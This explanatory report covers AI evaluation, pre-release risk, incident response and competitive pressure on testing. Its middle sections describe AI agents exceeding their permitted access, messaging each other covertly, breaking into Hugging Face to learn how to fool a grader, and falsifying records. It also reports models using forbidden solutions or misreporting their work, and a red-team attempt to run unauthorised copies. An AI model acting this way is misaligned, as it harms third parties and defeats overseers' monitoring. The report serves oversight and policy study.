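AI help can also make tests more accurate. In the same round of testing, Anthropic tried using Claude to compare results across its tests of AI research. This exposed grading failures and showed that Opus 4.6 had repeatedly used forbidden solutions in part of the task that involved speeding up AI code. Staff had found the same fault with Opus 4.5 by reading transcripts. Anthropic planned to use Claude more for this.

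### Harder tests and their cost

In November 2026, METR published an update on what models can do in AI research. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than its original ones.

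Models continued to improve exponentially at some hard-to-check work but were weaker at tasks that required judgement. They did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Yet METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if a design can meet the bar without being good enough for METR's staff to use. Matt Putz of METR expects trends in hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

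Companies' own work shows a similar gap between benchmark scores and real ability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. By METR's definition, these agents' 50% horizon on OpenAI's research would be a few hours at most, while even the lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours. The two sets of tasks differ, but a developer that relied on the coding tests alone could overestimate how close its models are to replacing researchers.

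The research group Epoch AI had a similar experience when it gave six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

More realistic tests cost much more than question sets, mainly because they need people. In another of Anthropic's biology trials for Opus 4.6, 20 molecular biologists with PhDs had up to 20 hours each. Those with the model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet. But the expert graders did not broadly judge any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed, and the trial found no significant difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5.

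METR has tried a design that compares models more directly. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a speedup of 1.8 times. This measures what people and AI can do together, which a test of the model alone would miss. But each result takes up to eight hours of a participant's time, and the pilot covered only one task.

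Another METR pilot compared how much AI agents and people would have to spend to get the same improvement in the contest to train a small language model quickly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that computing and operating costs could reach $10,000 per run. METR tested six models, so running each once could cost up to $60,000. After careful checking, METR found that the apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were random noise.

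Measuring how long people need also costs more when tasks are longer. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for skilled work in that pilot, one person's attempt at a 270-hour task would cost about $40,000, and the person might fail. The tasks behind METR's original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Even with tasks it has already built, METR cannot keep up with every release. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measuring a new model may take some time and that METR may skip some models entirely.

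## What can go wrong before a model is released?

A model can do harm while its developer is still training it, testing it or using it inside the company. A test just before release can protect the people who will use the model, but it comes too late to prevent this earlier harm.

Companies test cars, toys and medicines before selling them because the main danger is to the customer. But an AI model can endanger people who never use it, even if the developer never sells it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) made an early version of this argument. Thieves could steal the model, employees could secretly misuse it, or it could pursue goals that nobody intended. In that last case, it might sabotage research or copy itself to computers outside the company, perhaps even during training.

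Theft is particularly hard to guard against with a release test. A developer can withdraw a public model or stop using an internal one, but thieves can still steal it as long as the company keeps a copy. METR noted that researchers working with dangerous pathogens must take strong precautions long before anyone uses their work, and it wanted the same for developers of powerful AI. It recommended that they test a model for dangerous abilities before many of their staff start using it, monitor its use inside the company, and disclose dangerous abilities even in unreleased models.

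METR wanted developers to keep testing models before release. It thought these tests could prevent many harms, such as criminals using a public model for hacking, and called them probably necessary but not sufficient.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research went further in July 2026. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote on X, in a post quoted by Axios. He expected a capable model with bad aims to cause harm during training or internal tests. This is plausible for harm a model does on its own initiative, but less convincing for misuse, because a release still lets millions of people misuse a model that only a company's staff could use before.

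*Beware delaying public deployment* warns that a company might let an unreleased model take over its AI research, including the design of the next model. If the first model had bad aims, it could build a more powerful successor that shared them, and a government that waited for a public release would probably be too late to intervene. The essay also warns that delaying releases could be very harmful, because it would leave a large gap between the models the public knows and those inside the company.

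### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must find and exploit flaws in software.

OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, as testers often do. It also let some agents, each a running copy of a model with software tools, reason for far longer than its customers can let them. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

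About 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released the month before. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

Many of the tasks may have been impossible, and there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that were stuck on these tasks began to look for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave messages for one another in a software service they shared. They also gained access to the internet. Working together, they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took passwords, some private data and four private code repositories. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

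The dates below come mainly from the technical report and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account the company published the same day in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves the first message asking other agents for help |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission |
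| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| July 4–6 | The agents' activity knocks out the shared service, and OpenAI rebuilds it with tighter controls |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
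| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | Another security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects them to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |

OpenAI's best chance to prevent the intrusion was probably on June 27. Staff who investigated that day's alert correctly concluded that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the shared service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network, but the staff let the run continue.

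The leaders who handled the outage eight days later did not know about the message board or understand its importance, so they treated the problem as a break-in to one piece of software. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and restarted the tests. A day later, the agents had a new message board. OpenAI has since accepted that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in at Hugging Face to realise that its own agents were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

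OpenAI already had software that searched models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running on these tests. The company says that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had by then used the incident to improve its monitoring of this kind of behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence that the software would catch a new kind of misbehaviour. An earlier alert would also have helped only if the staff who received it had stopped the run.

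### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study how its agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the results. The three reviewers spent six days at OpenAI and had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board, as well as about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

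They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Some agents acted as coordinators and gave work to others. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing the test but might help the group.

The review also changed the explanation for the attack. OpenAI (2026) first said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get solutions to the test. But Wijk and colleagues found that the models had worked out within hours how to produce the answer to any task. The models had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the automated scorer would also check whether they had found the answer in the permitted way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

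OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check. The agents could have passed with the answers they already had, and the attack did not improve their scores.

According to the reviewers, the agents were trying to hide that they had cheated, and some worked on ways to falsify the record of their own actions. This explanation makes the incident more relevant to deception. At least 96 of the transcripts contained some falsified results. All the falsifications the reviewers saw were small trials and easy to spot, but the reviewers could not rule out subtler ones.

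Some of the evidence was reassuring. The agents often described their plans openly in their reasoning, and in the cases the reviewers saw, the plans were meant to fool the automated scorer, not a person. Monitoring the reasoning could therefore have exposed the plans.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Of 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. OpenAI describes one agent that reasoned it should not harm real systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. A few agents refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

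OpenAI traced some of this behaviour to training. It later reviewed the agents' reasoning and found that cheating and serious unauthorised communication had increased during a training run that helped produce the research model. The training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour, which made it more likely to recur.

OpenAI and the outside reviewers agreed in advance on a narrow scope for the review. The reviewers did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or whether its planned changes would work. They also could not run the research model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident. Outsiders therefore know about the missed warnings in May and June mainly because OpenAI disclosed them, and have not independently examined why its staff let the tests continue.

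There was so much material that the reviewers had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The reviewers did not catch it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report. The reviewers wrote that, apart from redactions noted in the text, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They admitted that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators had affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stood by their findings.

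### Why a release test would have missed it

The research model was a prototype that OpenAI said was "never intended for public release", so a rule requiring testing before release would not have applied to it, however strict the tests were. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public, but OpenAI was running it internally without the filters it uses for customers.

OpenAI's safety policy had a similar gap. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* required adequate safeguards before OpenAI deployed a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability. It required safeguards during development, regardless of release plans, only if the model reached the next level, "Critical". In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026).

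Customers also had better protection from these models than OpenAI's own network did. After the incident, the company tested how often a model would attack computer systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, using the instructions and software from its public products could cut the rate more than 100-fold. OpenAI had left those instructions and that software out of the original tests, so the models were most dangerous at a stage that release tests don't cover.

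Testing earlier does not solve the problem by itself. ExploitGym was an early test of a dangerous ability, broadly what METR had asked for in 2025. Testers have to let an unreleased model try to hack to find out how well it can, often before the developer has finished training it to behave safely. The attack by Mythos 5 on a real software project, described above, also began in a safety test. Lawrence Chan told Axios that earlier tests, closer monitoring and better isolation all help, but that it is hard to build a secure container for something much smarter than the people who built it.

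OpenAI called the incident an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That exact combination may well be rare, but the company's models had already used other people's passwords on Hugging Face's site in May, in a separate research run that OpenAI has not linked to the July intrusion. They had also got onto the internet more than once.

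### Other breaches

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in November that the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

OpenAI had another breakout in September, after it tightened its controls in response to the Hugging Face incident. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, a research model in training got around the company's network restrictions on September 20 and gained limited internet access, which it used to reach another company's chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

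Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that Anthropic is also among the companies that have disclosed attacks or other unauthorised actions by their models on outside websites and systems.

### What OpenAI says it has changed

Soon after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold even after smaller ones resumed. It also began to require chain-of-thought monitoring in all training and tests that give software tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

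The September breakout showed that the new controls were still too weak. Business Standard reports that OpenAI had cut many of the connections between its training systems and the internet but kept some for purposes such as logging. When the company told AI agents to attack the remaining connections, the agents found weaknesses in almost all of them.

OpenAI then decided to train its most advanced models without any internet access (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). This rule is simpler than trying to control what a model does online and should be easier to enforce. OpenAI plans to keep the rule until it thinks its safeguards are adequate, which leaves the company to decide when to lift it.

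On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's approach to three stages of a model's life. During research, OpenAI tries to contain the model. Before and during internal deployment, it tests the model's alignment and closely monitors the model's behaviour. Once the model is public, the company tries to protect against misuse by customers and misbehaviour by the model.

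The protections differ between training and internal deployment because the model's access differs. At OpenAI, a model in training has no live internet connection. Once it is deployed internally, staff can give it access to the internet, their Slack messages, and the company's code and internal systems, IT之家 reports. OpenAI therefore has to rely more on the model behaving well and on catching problems quickly. Keeping training offline does not protect against a model that starts to misbehave after it moves to internal use.

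OpenAI has also built a system called the Control Room, which can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. This could limit the damage from a fast-moving attack, but someone still has to give the order. Under rules that OpenAI announced in August, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The delay on June 27 occurred because staff had decided not to stop the run, not because stopping it took too long. The August rule therefore addresses that mistake more directly than the Control Room does.

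In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, they would do this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI said it was working towards full safety cases, and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries. By November, it was using an early form of the process and said that it would slow some releases.

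### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can verify more about the Hugging Face incident than about most failures inside an AI company, because the victim kept its own records. Hugging Face published a technical account on July 29, four weeks before OpenAI did. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face's account included lines of code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's report was nearly all text. OpenAI also had the security firm CrowdStrike check its main findings.

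Other companies have records to compare with OpenAI's account only when a model reaches their computers. Between July 13 and 19, agents attacked only OpenAI's own network, gaining full control of a group of its research computers. The outside reviewers did not examine those events.

Forlini pointed out that OpenAI had not published the exact instructions it gave the agents in the test. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions told each agent to use only one specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used any other method. This description is enough to show that the agents disobeyed, but other researchers would need the full wording to repeat the test properly.

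It is harder to check whether OpenAI's new controls work. A reader of the November policy cannot tell whether every advanced training run is really offline, whether staff follow the rules about alerts, or how often they have used the Control Room. An ordinary pre-release test would not reveal this either. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from GovAI, which studies AI policy, argues that outside testing has focused on models before release, although much of the risk depends on how developers use and govern them internally.

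OpenAI's November agreements with four outside assessors should help with part of this. In a passage quoted by thezvi, the company says the first assessments will focus on models during training and internal use. Apollo, for example, will have access to some unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and cases of misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged. But the projects do not cover whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, so the public still has to trust the company about many of the changes it says it has made.

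A more direct way to check such controls is to try to defeat them. Wiblin's *Landmark new METR report* describes one attempt at Anthropic, in which METR was involved. A tester spent three weeks inside the company pretending to be an evil version of Claude and looking for ways the model could run unauthorised copies of itself without getting caught. A test like this can find weaknesses before a model does, although a human tester may miss methods that a more capable model would find.

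## Does competition between developers shorten testing?

Safeguards like those OpenAI adopted after July take time and money. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use, and reports that securing the company's research systems had caused "great cost and delays". A developer that adopts such safeguards alone may lose customers and investors to its rivals. Longer testing before release has the same drawback, because the finished model earns nothing while competing models are on sale.

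### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build a very powerful AI in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

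A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter *µ* measures how much skill matters relative to cutting corners in deciding the race. When *µ* is small, a team can gain a lot by cutting corners.

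Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Gain and loss balance when

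*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity therefore both mean fewer precautions.

If each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams take more care and weaker ones take risks to catch up. If everyone knows everything, only the gap *Δ* between the top two teams matters. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to be less safe than the leader by *Δ*, for an expected payoff of *s* − *Δ*. Letting the leader win would give it *s*(1 − *e*). The two payoffs are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, so the leader takes few precautions when its lead is small and more as its lead grows.

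The table applies the paper's formulas to one case, with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster, 2 teams | Chance of disaster, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. At *µ* = 10, going from two such teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

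Knowing more about capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous too. The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, although at low *µ* and low *e* it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. AI developers know much more than that, because they publish benchmark scores with most releases. Armstrong and colleagues noted, however, that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

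The race model describes the AI market poorly in some ways. It assumes a single race with one winner, but real developers release new models every few months, and several developers make money at once. It leaves out the customers, courts and regulators who could punish a careless team. Its "safety level" also covers all precautions, not only testing. The model gives a reason to expect pressure on testing, but we can't use it to estimate how strong that pressure is.

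### An illustrative example

A simpler game with invented payoffs shows why two developers might both test less than they would like. Each chooses long or short testing without knowing the other's choice. Higher payoffs are better.

| | Rival tests for long | Rival tests briefly |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests for long | Developer 10, rival 10 | Developer 4, rival 14 |
| Developer tests briefly | Developer 14, rival 4 | Developer 7, rival 7 |

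If the rival tests at length, the developer gets 14 by testing briefly and 10 by testing at length. If the rival tests briefly, the developer gets 7 by testing briefly and 4 by testing at length. Brief testing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, and the same is true for the rival. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because both test briefly and get 7 each when they would have had 10 each if both had tested at length.

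A penalty on short testing can change the outcome. With a penalty of 5, a developer whose rival chooses long testing gets 9 from short testing and 10 from long testing. If the rival chooses short testing, the developer gets 2 from short testing and 4 from long testing. Any penalty above 4 makes long testing the better choice in both cases. With a penalty between 3 and 4, each developer does better by choosing the opposite of its rival, so one would choose long testing and the other short testing.

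The penalty for short testing can be a fine or the developer's own losses from an accident. Suppose that short testing raises the chance of a serious accident by 10 percentage points and that the developer would lose 45 if one happened. Short testing then adds an expected loss of 4.5, which is enough to make long testing worthwhile. But a developer has reason to count only its own losses, and much of the damage from an accident may fall on other people.

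Repetition could also help, since developers face this choice at every release. A developer that breaks an unspoken agreement to test for longer gains 4 once, then loses 3 at every later release if its rival tests briefly from then on. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile if the developer values each release at least 4/7 as much as the one before it. This works only if each company can see how long the other tests, and the table of testing windows above shows that developers often don't publish that information.

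### The pace of releases

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o fourteen months later. Between February 2025 and September 2026 it released at least seven major models, about one every three months, not counting smaller releases: GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) covered the last of these on September 3. Anthropic kept a similar pace, with at least seven major models between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, two of them in the same month.

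When models are replaced sooner, each week of extra testing takes up a larger share of a model's time as its company's best. Four weeks of extra testing take up less than 7% of that time if the model is replaced after 14 months, but nearly a third if it is replaced after three. Four weeks is roughly the standard in the European guidance mentioned earlier.

Competition could shorten testing, but the dates do not show that it did. METR's time with OpenAI's models grew between September 2024 and August 2025, while the company was releasing models quickly. Developers can also test one model while they train the next, so a fast release schedule does not force them to shorten testing. A model that differs only slightly from its predecessor may need less testing, so frequent releases could coincide with short testing periods even without competition.

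The same doubt applies to the April 2025 report that OpenAI had cut its testing from months to days, because automation could explain some of the change. The short windows that testers described to Axios in July 2026 have other possible causes too, such as voluntary access. There is no public document, such as an internal message moving a test's deadline because a rival was about to launch, that shows competition caused a particular cut.

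### Evidence from staff and company policies

People inside the companies say that competition keeps them from slowing down. On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, AI company staff published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. A few days later, Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei.

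The statement acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", as quoted in Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration of AI to a runaway nuclear reaction and wrote that survival depended on coordinating to slow the race.

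The statement is direct evidence about motives, since some of the signatories help decide how fast their companies move. But it concerns the speed of AI development overall, and nobody asked the signatories whether a rival had ever made them shorten a test. They were also asking for government help, which gave them a reason to stress how little they could do alone. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, so it was not simply a staff protest against their employers.

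Pachocki went further in a blog post that September. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he believed that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed for much longer. He did not say that current testing was therefore inadequate. Anthropic admitted that staff under time pressure had used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug its own tests. This is more relevant to whether competition shortens testing, but the company did not say whether the pressure came from rivals.

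Companies have also made allowances for competition in their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says the company may lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. This last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, although two companies could still lower their standards in turn, each keeping its own slightly higher than the other's previous ones.

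The clause applies to safeguards, so OpenAI could follow it fully without changing how long it tests. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* described the Preparedness Framework as still in use and evolving. By August, OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the clause may change.

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training powerful models if their abilities outran its ability to control them (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It explained the decision by pointing to what would happen if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead. This is the best public evidence that competition has changed a safety policy, because the company gave its rivals' behaviour as a reason. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built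 safely, which leaves the decision to the company's judgement at the time.

Dropping a promise to pause is different from shortening a test, but it makes a worrying result less certain to stop training, so the developer has less at stake in the test.

### When OpenAI held models back

A developer can hold back models despite competition, as OpenAI did when it delayed one and cancelled another within two months. On August 7, 2026, it determined that Astra, which it was still developing, might have a critical level of hacking ability. It slowed work on the model and told the US government that it planned to delay the release. According to Axios, this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

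OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning, described above, lasted two weeks. On August 18, OpenAI still had not moved many of GPT-6 Astra's training and testing jobs to more secure systems. It released the model 16 days later, at first to a limited set of organisations. It had never announced a launch date, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was, though it may have been only a few weeks.

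OpenAI's cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra is a stronger case. The company planned to release the model in October but cancelled the launch in late September, a day before its annual developer conference. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. Its accounts to users of what it had done were less accurate, and it stayed less reliably within the limits of its task.

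GPT-6.1 was otherwise a better product than GPT-6 Astra. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, it wrote better, managed more complex work alone and was less prone to "laziness". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between a model that stays within its boundaries and one that keeps working when a task gets hard. OpenAI hoped to build later models on the same base, which would limit its losses.

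In this case, a company had an improved model almost ready to sell but gave up the launch after its own tests found a fault. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers test only for show. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o despite its testers' unease. By September 2026 it could point to worse scores, which are harder to overrule than a vague feeling that something is off.

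The cancellation also fits the illustrative game if the penalty is high enough. By late September OpenAI had already faced the Hugging Face intrusion and the breach of an Australian government portal, and Florida's attorney general was suing it. A Senate subcommittee was due to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents that same week. Releasing a model that OpenAI's own tests had found more deceptive could have done the company serious harm. Something therefore outweighed competition in this case, but an outsider can't tell how much of that was principle and how much was fear of another scandal.

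Even without lawsuits, developers have a selfish reason to take care over security, because a failure can delay their own work. Extra checks in June might have taken OpenAI days, while the Hugging Face intrusion held up OpenAI's largest planned training run for weeks. A developer that has learned this may take more care to protect its schedule, but it will have less reason to guard against harms that fall mainly on others, such as slow damage to users.

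In November, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 as an example of delaying a model that needs more time to meet its safety standards, and accepted that its new requirements slow its releases. In a September post covered by Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman had written that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness. He added that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would continue to be rapid.

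### The "Race to the Top"

Amodei thinks competition can also make developers more careful. In what he calls the Race to the Top, a company that adopts a responsible practice attracts talented staff, and its rivals copy the practice to compete for them. He writes that he has asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice brought them to Anthropic, and that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media.

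He does not deny that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom. He also admits that Anthropic's strategy of leading gives it more influence over other companies but speeds up the whole field. He believes that Anthropic's record justifies this strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

The recent spread of embedded evaluators offers some support. On the day Anthropic committed to them, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. He was openly answering Amodei, which is better evidence of influence than the timing alone. But OpenAI had already invited outsiders to study the Hugging Face incident, so it had its own reasons, and its later agreements copied only part of the practice.

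Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the thezvi newsletter quoted earlier, is unconvinced. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence as well as racing to the top, and that it leads other companies to do both. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the gain in safety is too small to make up for the extra speed. He also notes that a company can influence others without being in the lead, which Amodei concedes in a footnote.

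Mowshowitz likes the hiring story but notes that applicants to Anthropic know it values cultural fit, so they may praise its safety practices to get the job. Rivals would then overestimate how much those practices matter to good candidates. He thinks the effect is usually beneficial anyway. He also thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that puts it at a disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and at other times has little choice.

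The disagreement between Amodei and Mowshowitz depends on how much safer Anthropic has made other developers and how much it has sped them up. Nobody has measured either effect. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues supports a small part of each man's case. In the model, a developer with a large lead can take more precautions, which favors Amodei. But this benefit disappears if the leader's success brings rivals close behind it, which is roughly what Mowshowitz fears.

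Competition for recruits probably works best at spreading practices that are easy to advertise. A recruit can tell a rival company that Anthropic has outside evaluators in its offices. It is harder to attract recruits with an extra week of testing, particularly if the company does not publish how long it tested.

### The legal obstacle to slowing down together

Both sides can escape a prisoner's dilemma by agreeing to cooperate, but competing American companies cannot freely make such agreements. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

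Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts judge such agreements in two ways. They treat some, such as price fixing and agreements that only limit output, as illegal regardless of their effects. For others, they apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. A promise by rivals to slow down together could count as a limit on output, and a safety motive probably would not make it legal if it did. The law firm thinks a court would treat companies quite differently if they invested jointly in safety research but each decided its own timetable.

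Four AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in federal court in California on September 18, 2026, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying customers. According to Huamani, they claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Much of their case rests on the events of September 12, when Amodei published his call for an industry-wide slowdown and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly backed it. They also cite the July staff statement as an early sign of coordination.

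The plaintiffs, who are subscribers, will have to prove that there was an agreement, and four executives can publicly support the same idea without making one. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself for safety, so their claim would not apply to a decision like OpenAI's to cancel GPT-6.1, or to a developer's choice to double its own testing time.

Amodei anticipated this problem in his September essay, writing that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" but would not have to take part in them. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reported that by October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers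 Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies worried that special treatment would strengthen the largest developers.

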